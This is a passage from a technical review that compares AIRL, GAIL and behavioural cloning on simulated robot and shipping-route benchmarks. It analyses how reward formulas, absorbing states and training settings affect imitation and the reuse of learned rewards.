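(At least one copy of the paper in circulation lacks the minus sign on the random policy's Half-Cheetah return. The negative value is almost certainly right. The task rewards forward speed and charges for torque, so random movements should earn less than nothing, and a return of +988.4 would mean that state-only AIRL did worse than random. With the positive value, GAIL's score on this task would be 0.80 and state-action AIRL's 1.03.)

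The performance difference that Fu and colleagues call "negligible" is between GAIL and state-action AIRL. Each method scores higher on two tasks, by at most 0.07, and their mean scores differ by 0.01. State-only AIRL, the version whose reward transferred to a changed environment, averages 0.12 less than state-action AIRL and scores 0.34 less on Half-Cheetah.

State-only AIRL may fall behind on some tasks because their true rewards penalize torque, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot express. In the standard versions of these tasks, the penalty is tiny on Swimmer and Pendulum but noticeable on Ant and Half-Cheetah. State-only AIRL then treats an expert's attempts to save effort as a preference for different states. Fu and colleagues also made the reward term linear, which restricted it further. They tested neither explanation.

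The experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference between GAIL and state-action AIRL. Both came close to the expert with 50 demonstrations, whereas GAIL had matched its expert on HalfCheetah in 2016 with only four heavily subsampled trajectories. The expert's Half-Cheetah return was also modest, at 1,811 compared with about 12,400 for the expert that Ni and colleagues trained three years later, although the versions of the task may differ. Fu and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs, so we cannot tell whether a gap of 0.07 is larger than chance.

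Their further conclusion, that inferring a reward is no less efficient than direct imitation, needs qualification. The approach that Ho and Ermon called "indirect" recovers a cost function first and then a policy, whereas AIRL alternates between the two, as GAIL does. The comparison is evidence that a reward can be learned inside GAIL's training loop without lowering scores much, but it doesn't show that the older approach was fast. Because it covers only final scores, it also doesn't show whether one method needed less experience to reach them.

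### Ten runs per task

A later test with more runs is less favourable to AIRL. The results appear in imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which accompanies an open-source library of imitation learning algorithms and gives no date for the runs. It covers five simulated robots, with ten runs per method on each. The normalised scores, with the standard deviation between runs, are:

| Task | AIRL | GAIL | BC |
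|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.981 ± 0.184 | 0.995 ± 0.051 | 0.844 ± 0.062 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.627 ± 0.412 | 0.963 ± 0.019 | 0.923 ± 0.019 |
| Hopper | 0.921 ± 0.373 | 0.935 ± 0.057 | 1.003 ± 0.002 |
| Swimmer | 0.970 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.254 | 0.935 ± 0.032 |
| Walker2d | 0.461 ± 0.264 | 0.959 ± 0.036 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |
| Mean | 0.792 | 0.939 | 0.932 |

AIRL's mean score is 0.15 below GAIL's, and Walker2d accounts for two thirds of this gap. The gap on Walker2d is about six times its standard error, too large to plausibly be chance. The gap on HalfCheetah is 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. AIRL leads on Swimmer by only 1.5 standard errors, and the two methods are level on Ant and Hopper.

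AIRL's main weakness here is that its scores vary widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, they average 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.41. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation for that mean cannot exceed about 0.5, so some runs must have come close to the expert while others failed badly. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, is 0.918 for AIRL and 0.957 for GAIL, a much smaller gap than between the plain means. A typical AIRL run is thus nearly as good as a typical GAIL run, but AIRL has more bad runs. These are hard to weed out in practice, because someone who needs imitation learning usually has no true reward with which to identify them.

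This variation also weakens the 2017 result. If AIRL's runs on Half-Cheetah varied as much in 2017 as they did in the library's benchmark, an average over five runs would have had a standard error of 0.18, and Fu and colleagues could easily have missed a true gap as large as the 0.34 in the table above. AIRL did well in both tests on Ant and Swimmer, the other two tasks that the tests have in common.

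It is unclear from the summary whether AIRL's reward could depend on the action, so the low scores may belong to either version. The summary's confidence intervals are unreliable, since the one for GAIL's interquartile mean (0.965 to 0.970) does not contain the estimate itself. DAgger, which asks the expert for further labels, has the highest mean (0.995), but its scores seem to use a different reference expert. On Swimmer, its return is lower than AIRL's (283.8 against 286.7), but its normalised score is higher.

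The tasks come from a suite called seals, whose episodes have a fixed length, so GAIL's always-positive reward gives it no unfair advantage.

### A failure with soft actor-critic, and a reply

Ni and colleagues report a far worse result for AIRL. To compare several methods with their own, f-IRL, they used SAC as the policy algorithm for all of them, replacing TRPO in AIRL. They also made every learned reward and discriminator depend on the state alone. The table shows each policy's return as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over three runs, with one demonstration and with sixteen. Ni and colleagues set negative fractions to zero.

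| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| BC | 0.00, 0.16 | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.47 |
| Ordinary discriminator, logit as reward | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.62 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.81 |

AIRL's hopper earned a return of about 49, compared with roughly 3,500 for the expert, which means it fell over almost at once. Ni and colleagues write that AIRL did poorly "even after tremendous tuning" and cite two other teams with similar findings. The comparison does not include GAIL. The closest method in it, from Ghasemipour and colleagues, uses AIRL's reward formula with an ordinary discriminator instead of AIRL's special one.

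The successful methods also saw only states, so a state-only reward is not enough to make imitation fail. It may handicap AIRL more than the others, because only AIRL relies on a shaping term to reproduce the expert's action probabilities. But state-only AIRL scored 0.67 or more on every task in 2017, so this handicap cannot explain scores near zero.

A more likely cause is that AIRL's policy had too little training. For every 1,000 steps in the environment, Ni and colleagues updated AIRL's policy and reward once each, but put the ordinary discriminator and its policy through 100 rounds of updates. If that description is literal, AIRL's policy had a hundredth of the training. Maximum entropy IRL trained its policy for ten episodes before each reward update.

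The weight on the entropy bonus may also have been wrong. Ni and colleagues gave SAC's bonus a weight of 1 for AIRL but only 0.2 for the expert. A weight of 1 was correct if SAC received $f$ alone, but it made the learner act too randomly if SAC received AIRL's usual reward, which already includes an entropy bonus. Ni and colleagues don't specify which reward they used.

Whatever the reason for AIRL's failure, the table is evidence that learning a reward need not harm imitation. Maximum entropy IRL also infers a reward, and it did better than the ordinary discriminator on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and about equally well on Hopper. On Ant it was slightly behind with one demonstration and ahead with sixteen. The three versions of f-IRL, which also learn a reward, scored between 0.63 and 0.98. In these experiments, inferring a reward required additional policy training between reward updates,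 a requirement much like the one Ho and Ermon had complained about.

Zhang and colleagues replied in 2024. They list seven papers from 2018 to 2022, including the one by Ni and colleagues, that criticise AIRL's imitation. They argue that the method works well if one trains the policy properly. Their version uses SAC and makes several policy updates after each discriminator update to keep the discriminator from overfitting.

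Zhang and colleagues tested this on Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with five runs each, using a SAC expert. They say AIRL with SAC learned much faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's return on these tasks. They report learning curves but no table of scores to compare with those of Ni and colleagues.

This makes it implausible that AIRL and SAC are simply incompatible, but it does not refute the criticism. Zhang and colleagues changed both the policy algorithm and the number of updates, so it is unclear which change helped. They also filled the demonstration buffer to a size of up to a million, while the sixteen trajectories of Ni and colleagues contain about 16,000 state-action pairs. The criticism concerned small sets of demonstrations, although AIRL does work with fewer than a million in some settings. The experiment includes neither GAIL nor BC, and Zhang and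 colleagues say they do not claim an advantage over newer imitation methods.

The choice of policy algorithm can also make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues ran AIRL ten times on a maze task with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and the returns varied widely between runs. They suspect that a deterministic policy explores too little and barely overlaps with the expert's data, so the discriminator's output provides almost no gradient to learn from.

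Even AIRL's defenders do not propose one configuration that is best at both imitation and learning a reward to use elsewhere. They recommend SAC only for imitation, and PPO for learning the reward.

### The same tuning budget for both methods

A method can do worse on a benchmark because the other methods had better settings. Ni and colleagues report that their ordinary discriminator worked on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d only if they normalised the observations, and on HalfCheetah only if they did not. Arulkumaran and Lillrank therefore gave every method in their comparison the same tuning budget, an automatic search with 20 trials per method and task. All the reinforcement learning methods used PPO, and the adversarial ones used the same penalty against overfitting.

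GAIL and AIRL also used the same reward formula, the logit, so they differed mainly in the form of the discriminator. Arulkumaran and Lillrank write AIRL's reward term as a function of state and action. The table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations. The first row is the average return in the demonstrations, and the last is for PPO trained directly on the true reward.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
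|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 ± 105 | 787 ± 104 | 1078 ± 326 | 1107 ± 418 |
| BC | 629 ± 19 | 509 ± 186 | 1006 ± 12 | 220 ± 24 |
| GAIL | 421 ± 183 | −863 ± 638 | 13 ± 1 | 281 ± 211 |
| AIRL | 270 ± 59 | 24 ± 511 | 445 ± 205 | 322 ± 211 |
| PPO, true reward | 936 ± 551 | 1299 ± 300 | 1114 ± 332 | 536 ± 246 |

AIRL is ahead of GAIL on three tasks, clearly on Hopper and probably on HalfCheetah, while GAIL has the better average on Ant. This is roughly the opposite of the library's benchmark, in which GAIL won on HalfCheetah. Neither method imitated well, though. GAIL collapsed on Hopper, and AIRL reached less than half the return of the demonstrations there. BC beat both methods on every task except Walker2D.

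The policy algorithm explains some of the poor results. On Walker2D, PPO reached only half the demonstrations' return even when trained on the true reward, so an imitator that relies on PPO is unlikely to do better. The hyperparameter search was also limited to 20 trials, which is few for methods with so many settings. It picked the settings with the highest true return, which a real user of imitation learning could not measure. The best method overall was GMMIL, which replaces the trained classifier with a fixed measure of similarity between the two sets of data. Arulkumaran and Lillrank therefore recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

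They also timed the methods. A million steps on Hopper took 2,653 seconds with GAIL and 2,819 with AIRL, so AIRL's special discriminator added 6% to the computing time. BC finished in 18 seconds. On this measure, learning a reward alongside the policy adds far less time than training in the environment does.

Recent comparisons do not settle which method imitates better. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) changed only the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's on Brax, a physics simulator, and poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. However, the experiment did not use AIRL's special discriminator, and the shared settings may have suited one formula better than another.

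*ARM-IRL* (2025) found that AIRL did better than GAIL on a very different problem, restoring power to critical customers by operating switches and rerouting communications. GAIL coped with parts of the problem but did much worse on the combined version, while AIRL outperformed the expert after training on 150,000 transitions. The experiment measured the number of steps needed to restore power to every critical customer, so a good policy ends the episode early. GAIL's usual reward is positive at every step, which encourages longer episodes. If the experiment used that reward, part of AIRL's lead may come from using the logit as its reward, which can be negative, rather than from its discriminator.

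Other recent papers include AIRL and GAIL mainly as background for newer work. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) has AIRL, GAIL and BC among its baselines on four MuJoCo robots. *GRAIL* (2026) tried several settings for these three methods, but it studies how to recognise an agent's goal. *SD2AIL* (2025) compares its method with BC and GAIL but not AIRL, and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) includes only BC of the three. Researchers who present a new method have little reason to tune the old ones carefully, so Arulkumaran and Lillrank's 2021 comparison remains more informative on this question, although its scores are weak.

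### When behavioural cloning is enough

BC came within 0.01 of GAIL's mean score in the imitation library's benchmark and beat GAIL on three of four tasks in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's experiment. In 2016, by contrast, GAIL beat BC by a wide margin on most of the MuJoCo tasks. One reason for the difference is how much of each demonstration the learner sees.

Ho and Ermon kept about 50 state-action pairs from a typical MuJoCo episode of 1,000 steps, or every twentieth step. Many later experiments copied this thinning, although someone who has recorded an expert would be unlikely to discard 95% of the recording. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also used it, while agreeing with other researchers that it has little practical justification.

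Thinning hurts BC more than GAIL because the two methods use the data differently. Suppose we keep only every twentieth junction from the cyclist's rides. BC learns what she does at those junctions and has to guess what she does at the others from similar junctions that remain. Each bad guess can start a chain of further errors.

GAIL uses the same records as a sample of where she goes. Every twentieth junction is still a fair sample if the counting starts at a different point on each ride. To visit those junctions as often as she does, the learner must find its way between them, which it learns to do by practising in the environment. The same argument applies to AIRL, but the version with a shaping term also needs the state that follows each action, so whoever thins the data has to keep that state with every state-action pair.

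With complete recordings, BC has an example for nearly every situation along the expert's path, which leaves fewer gaps where errors can start. Arulkumaran and Lillrank note that *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* had already reported in 2018 that BC competes with GAIL when BC has a large dataset.

How much data remains matters more than whether it has been thinned. Arulkumaran and Lillrank began with a million transitions, so keeping every twentieth still left 50,000 pairs, 250 times as many as in Ho and Ermon's smallest sets. That was enough for BC to match or nearly match the demonstrations on Ant and Hopper, but not on Walker2D.

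Having more pairs does not guarantee success either. Ni and colleagues, who do not mention any thinning, trained BC on sixteen HalfCheetah trajectories, or about 16,000 pairs, and it reached only 2% of the expert's return. In 2016, BC had scored 0.84 on HalfCheetah with 25 thinned trajectories, or about 1,250 pairs. Ni and colleagues had a much faster expert, and faster running presumably leaves less time to correct an error. The expert they recorded also chose its actions partly at random, as did the copies they scored. Their experiments do not separate the effects of these differences, but they do show that training against a classifier can be worth the effort. With a single demonstration, the ordinary discriminator reached 71% of the expert's return on this task, while BC failed.

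All of these experts are trained policies, which makes their demonstrations unusually consistent. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Orsini and colleagues, 2021) compared artificial demonstrations with human ones and found that the best design choices differ. Orsini and colleagues warn that methods developed only on artificial data may do poorly with human demonstrations. The rankings of AIRL, GAIL and BC on simulated robots may therefore not hold for recordings of people, who hesitate, vary their approach and react to things the learner cannot see.

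## Which parts of each method help or hurt imitation

AIRL differs from GAIL in its reward formula (the logit instead of $-\log(1-D)$), in the $\log\pi$ that its discriminator subtracts from $f$, and in its shaping term. The state-only version also leaves the action out of the reward term $g$. Comparing whole methods doesn't show which of these parts caused a good or bad score, but researchers can switch most of them on or off separately.

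The reward formula also works with an ordinary discriminator, and many researchers use it that way. Examples include the published algorithm of *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the method Arulkumaran and Lillrank call "GAIL", and the method *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* calls "AIRL".

None of these methods recovers a reward, because the logit of an ordinary discriminator goes to zero as the learner approaches the expert. A good result reported as "AIRL" may therefore provide no evidence about learning rewards.

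### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total for an episode of $T$ steps by $cT$, ignoring discounting. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change which policy is best. If the policy can affect the length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. GAIL's reward therefore has a built-in preference for long episodes when it is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and for short episodes when it is $\log D$, which is always negative.

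*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* illustrates the problem with a three-state environment, which we can picture as a bicycle ride. The cyclist rides from a first junction to a second and then home, where the episode ends. The learner turns back once at the second junction before riding home, so it makes the first move twice. That move is half of each rider's actions, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for it. The final move home is half of the cyclist's actions but a quarter of the learner's, so the best discriminator outputs ⅔. Suppose it outputs 0.01 for turning back, which the cyclist never does.

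The second example is a walking robot early in training, when the discriminator outputs 0.1 at every step. The robot can fall after 20 steps or stumble on for 200. The table gives the undiscounted total reward in both examples.

| Reward | Ride straight home | Turn back once | Fall after 20 steps | Fall after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.79 | 2.50 | 2.1 | 21.1 |
| $\log D$ | −1.10 | −6.40 | −46.1 | −460.5 |
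| logit | 0.69 | −3.90 | −43.9 | −439.4 |

The always-positive reward favours the detour, even though the discriminator correctly classifies turning back as something the cyclist would never do. The learner loses almost nothing by turning back and collects the reward for the first move a second time. The detour still earns more with a discount factor of 0.99. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, cites a threshold for an idealised reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other. With that reward, going back and forth forever in this example earns $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and riding home earns $1+\gamma$, so the endless loop earns more whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.618.

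On the walking task, $-\log(1-D)$ correctly favours staying upright, while the other two rewards favour falling immediately. With an optimal discriminator, the logit's average over the learner's own data is minus the reverse KL divergence, as in the argument of Ghasemipour and colleagues. This average is negative until the learner matches the expert, so the logit usually penalises staying in the episode, although some researchers call it neutral because it can be positive or negative.

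A positive reward can even produce good scores without any imitation. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports training a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a fixed discriminator that output ½ for every input. The policy used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than behavioural cloning. High scores for GAIL on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that its discriminator has learned much about the expert.

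Wang tested eight reward formulas with an ordinary discriminator, using PPO and five demonstrations per task. These are the normalised scores for three of them, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Episode ends if the robot falls | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
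| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The three formulas do equally well when the length of the episode is fixed. When a fall ends the episode, only the positive formula works reliably, as one would expect from the robot example. The policy algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the logit formula worked well with TD3 instead of PPO.

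A positive reward isn't enough for good imitation either. Wang also tried $e^D$, which is at least 1 at every step, and it scored −0.01 on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d. Its guaranteed reward for surviving may outweigh the reward for resembling the expert.

Wang concludes that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than people think. But the experiment could hardly have shown the harm of an always-positive reward, because none of its six tasks rewards the agent for ending the episode early.

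These results suggest another explanation for GAIL's return of only 13 on Hopper in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison. To avoid bias, they gave GAIL the logit as its reward. The same combination failed on Hopper in Wang's experiment, so the collapse may be due to the borrowed reward formula rather than GAIL's discriminator.

### Absorbing states

Most implementations stop adding rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero forever after. Zero is lower than any value of $-\log(1-D)$ and higher than any value of $\log D$. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* replaces this arbitrary zero with a learned reward. It adds an "absorbing" state that follows the end of an episode and leads only to itself. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator trains on it in both the expert's and the learner's data.

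Suppose we add one step in the absorbing state to each ride in the cyclist example. This step is a third of the cyclist's data and a fifth of the learner's, so the best discriminator outputs 0.63 for being at home. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then 0.98 for every step after arrival. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward is 97.7 for riding straight home and 96.4 for turning back first, so the detour no longer increases the learner's reward.

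The same change stops the walking robot from avoiding penalties by falling. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data, and the discriminator's output for that state soon becomes very low. At an output of 0.01, the logit is −4.6 per step, which is worse than the −2.2 per step for continuing to stumble.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, this made a large difference on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly. The demonstrations came from people using a virtual reality headset. With $-\log(1-D)$ and no absorbing states, the learner failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, whereas the full method learned quickly. The full method also used the logit, so the absorbing states may not account for all of the improvement.

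Arulkumaran and Lillrank left out absorbing states because they considered these important mainly for tasks such as reaching a target. The robot example shows that absorbing states also matter on walking tasks if the reward is usually negative.

### Which reward formula imitates best

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2021), Orsini and colleagues studied more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents. They used ten tasks. Five were MuJoCo locomotion tasks, and in the other five a simulated five-fingered hand had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a person. All the other demonstrations came from trained agents. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth state-action pair kept.

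Orsini and colleagues drew all settings at random instead of changing one at a time. This prevents a formula from scoring best only because the other settings were fixed at values that suited it. They compared the 95th percentile of the scores for each option, which is roughly the expected score of the best of 13 random configurations. Each agent's score is its average over ten evaluations during training, so slow learning lowers the score even if the final policy is good.

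The ranking of the reward formulas depended on absorbing states. Without them, GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the others on tasks with episodes of variable length. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this success came more from the formula's bias towards long episodes than from imitation. With absorbing states, it lost this advantage and fell behind on Humanoid and the pen task. AIRL's logit was the best formula on every task with demonstrations from trained agents, and $\log D$ was only marginally worse.

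On the two tasks with human demonstrations, GAIL's formula was best. The people could stop when they considered the task done, but the learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Suppose the learner has to spend a tenth of its time in states the person never visited. The reverse KL divergence, which the logit minimises, is then infinite if the discriminator is perfect. Those states add only $0.1\log 2$, or about 0.07, to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this bounded penalty explains the result.

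Two tasks are little evidence for a general rule about human demonstrations. The scores also measure the environment's own reward, which was not exactly what the demonstrators were pursuing. On the hammer task, the best configuration ended with a normalised score of 5.55, where 1 is the level of the human demonstrations. A policy that scores so far above its demonstrators does the task well but does not imitate them faithfully.

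Episode length may also explain why AIRL's formula did well on simulated robots but poorly on simplified Atari games in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The robots' episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, while the games varied in length. The paper attributes the poor results to mostly negative rewards, which encourage the agent to end the game early. On Space Invaders, most of the logits during training were between −1 and 0, although those policies were trained on other reward formulas.

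The experimenters also had a language model propose 200 new formulas and tested each one on Space Invaders. With $x$ for the logit, the winner was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1].$$

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. It beat all the older formulas on the Atari games and had the highest mean score on the robots. Since it is always positive, it could still encourage the agent to loop on tasks it should finish quickly.

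### The parts that make a reward recoverable

The $\log\pi$ term keeps $f$ informative when the learner matches the expert, but Orsini and colleagues found that it significantly hurt imitation. They tested it only with PPO and SAC, because the other two policy algorithms in the study learn deterministic policies, which have no usable $\log\pi$. Most of the harm occurred with SAC, and they attribute this to SAC being off-policy, meaning that it trains on stored data from many earlier policies.

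The reason is visible in the formula. Let $\rho_B$ describe the stored data and $\pi_B(a|s)$ the frequency of each action in it. The discriminator compares the expert with this mixture but subtracts the log-probability of the current policy $\pi$. A fully trained $f$ is then

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_B(s)}+\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_B(a|s)}.$$

The last term is zero if all the data come from the current policy. Suppose instead that the stored data contain equal numbers of left and right turns at the cyclist's junction, while the current policy turns left 90% of the time. If the state frequencies match, $f$ is 0.27 for left and −2.92 for right, a difference of 3.2, although the cyclist's advantages differ by only 1. This difference also changes whenever the policy does, so the network has to keep relearning it.

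Arnob (2020) met the same difficulty in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that AIRL's discriminator "does not work off the shelf" with SAC. Arnob tried four variants. Two of them kept $\log\pi$ in the discriminator but trained the policy only on the reward term $g$, which avoids counting the entropy bonus twice, since SAC adds its own. Arnob reports that imitation was best with a state-only reward, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found with TRPO.

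Off-policy algorithms need far less experience than PPO or TRPO. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that its off-policy training reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average. If the $\log\pi$ term rules out such algorithms, recovering a reward with AIRL takes more experience than off-policy imitation does, even where AIRL's final scores are as good as GAIL's.

The shaping term had little effect in the study by Orsini and colleagues. This is expected when $g$ receives the action and the next state, because $g$ can then represent everything the shaping term could add. The term matters most when $g$ receives only the current state, but the reported average covers all input types.

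Giving the discriminator the action as well as the state improved imitation only slightly, and on the door task with human demonstrations, imitation was better without the action. Different actions usually lead to different states, so a learner that visits the same states as the expert has to act much like the expert anyway.

State-only AIRL imitated less well than state-action AIRL in 2017. If hiding the action does little harm to other discriminators, the missing information probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Part of the gap may arise because AIRL relies on the shaping term to reproduce the expert's action probabilities, whereas an ordinary state-only discriminator doesn't have to reproduce them.

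Orsini and colleagues list the best value they found for each setting. The list includes SAC, absorbing states, a discriminator that takes states and actions as input, and AIRL's reward formula, but not the $\log\pi$ term or the shaping term. This combines GAIL's discriminator with AIRL's reward formula. Such a method imitates well but does not learn a reusable reward, so the success of "the AIRL reward" in this study is not evidence that a method can learn such a reward and still imitate as well.

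The harm from the $\log\pi$ term does not prove that learning a reward must make imitation worse. Orsini and colleagues point out that AIRL's discriminator changes were meant to recover transferable rewards, which they did not test, and the harm came mainly from off-policy training. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison using PPO, which in effect tests the $\log\pi$ and shaping terms together, AIRL had the higher average on three of four tasks.

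### Settings that can reverse a comparison

Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the observations, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or policy algorithm. Rescaling could help or hurt a great deal depending on the environment. A small difference between AIRL and GAIL under a single rescaling scheme is therefore weak evidence about either method.

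Regularisation, which keeps the discriminator from memorising the demonstrations, can also change the ranking of reward formulas. Orsini and colleagues found it unnecessary on the four easier locomotion tasks but important on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, worked best overall. But in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, it lowered the score of GAIL's formula on three simplified Atari games from 0.85 to 0.32. The newly discovered formula scored 0.80 with or without it, so adding spectral normalisation moved GAIL's formula from slightly ahead to far behind.

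## Training new policies on the learned reward

Reward formulas and regularisation affect how well a policy learns while the discriminator keeps adapting to it. A reusable reward must also work after it is frozen, when a new, randomly initialised policy trains on it. Training the new policy in an environment with different dynamics is a much harder test than training it in the environment of the demonstrations.

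### Why a frozen reward might fail

Ni and colleagues argue that adversarial methods do not learn a "stationary" reward, meaning one that reproduces the expert's behaviour when a new policy is trained on it from scratch until convergence. An adversarial method changes the reward after every policy update, so the reward at any moment only has to improve the current policy. They conclude that the final reward "cannot be used for training a new policy from scratch".

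The example of the cyclist's junction shows when this objection holds. The cyclist turns left with probability 0.73. Suppose we stop training at one of three points, freeze the best discriminator for the learner at that point, and use it to train a new policy with an entropy bonus of weight 1. We again assume that the old learner reaches the junction as often as the cyclist does. The table shows how often the new policy turns left in each case.

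| Old learner's probability of turning left | New policy on GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ | New policy on the logit | New policy on AIRL's $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 33% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.73 (same as the cyclist) | 50% | 50% | 73% |

GAIL's reward and the logit depend on the old learner. If that learner turned left too often, the frozen reward favours turning right, and the new policy turns right too often because the reward no longer updates to correct it. AIRL's $f$ is the same for all three old learners, so training on it produces the correct policy in every row.

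The objection therefore applies to GAIL's reward and to the logit, but not to the $f$ of a fully trained AIRL discriminator once the state frequencies match. In their introduction, Ni and colleagues list AIRL among the methods with a non-stationary reward, but in their table of methods they list it as recovering a stationary one.

### Retraining on simulated robots

Ni and colleagues ran this test on several rewards, learning each from a single demonstration and then training a new SAC policy on it until convergence. The table compares the returns of the new policies with those of the policies trained alongside the rewards, as fractions of the expert's return. The figures for f-IRL, their own method, are averages over its three versions.

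| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | original | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | new | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | original | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | new | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| AIRL | original | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | new | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

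For the first two methods, new policies trained on the frozen reward did at least as well as the originals. On Ant they did better, perhaps because they could train to convergence on a fixed reward.

The new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored −0.03, but the policy trained alongside that reward had reached only 0.19. That was far from the expert's performance, so there was no reason to expect $f$ to equal $\log\pi_E$. Ni and colleagues skipped this test on the other three robots because AIRL had imitated the expert so badly on them. Their result confirms that a failed AIRL run leaves a useless reward, but we can't tell from it what a successful run would leave. They did not train a new policy on GAIL's discriminator, although their objection applies most directly to it.

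They did examine GAIL's discriminator on a smaller problem. An agent starts in the corner of a square room and must match an expert that spends equal time in every part of the room. A fixed reward has to rise with distance from the corner, or the agent will spend too much time near its starting point. Maximum entropy IRL and f-IRL both learned such a reward. GAIL's discriminator had a different pattern, which would not spread a new agent evenly across the room. As in the junction example, this is probably because the discriminator reflects where the old learner went too often or too rarely, which can be quite different from the reward a new learner needs.

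### Retraining on Arctic shipping routes

*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of AIRL, using 3,186 recorded voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The study divides the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step a ship moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The learner receives 20 features, including sea ice, wind, attributes of the ship, and the distance and bearing to the destination.

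After learning a reward, they froze it and trained a new policy on it with PPO. They then measured how often this policy reached the destination within 512 steps, on voyages by ships that were not in the training data. The dynamics stayed the same throughout. These are the averages over three runs, with standard deviations where the paper gives them:

| Frozen reward | Destinations reached |
|---|---|
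| AIRL's state-only $g$ | 80.9% ± 6.1 |
| GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
| PEMIRL | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| Logit of an ordinary discriminator | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| PEMIRL, original code | 35.0% ± 24.0 |
| Linear maximum causal entropy reward | 17.5% |
| No reward, random moves | 8.9% |

In this study, "AIRL" means the ordinary discriminator with the logit as its reward, which lacks the $\log\pi$ term. The version with the discriminator of Fu and colleagues is called "canonical AIRL", and the 80.9% is for its state-only reward. PEMIRL adds a hidden code for each ship, inferred from a few of that ship's voyages. The study mainly tested whether this code helps, and it did not.

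This is direct evidence that AIRL's special discriminator can produce a better reward than an ordinary one. The gap between $g$ and the ordinary logit is about six standard errors. The gap between $g$ and GAIL's reward is about 2.7 standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs each. The experiment doesn't show which part of AIRL was responsible, because the canonical version simultaneously adds the $\log\pi$ term, adds the shaping term and removes the action from the reward. The environment also suits AIRL's theory unusually well, since moves are deterministic and a ship can always stay where it is.

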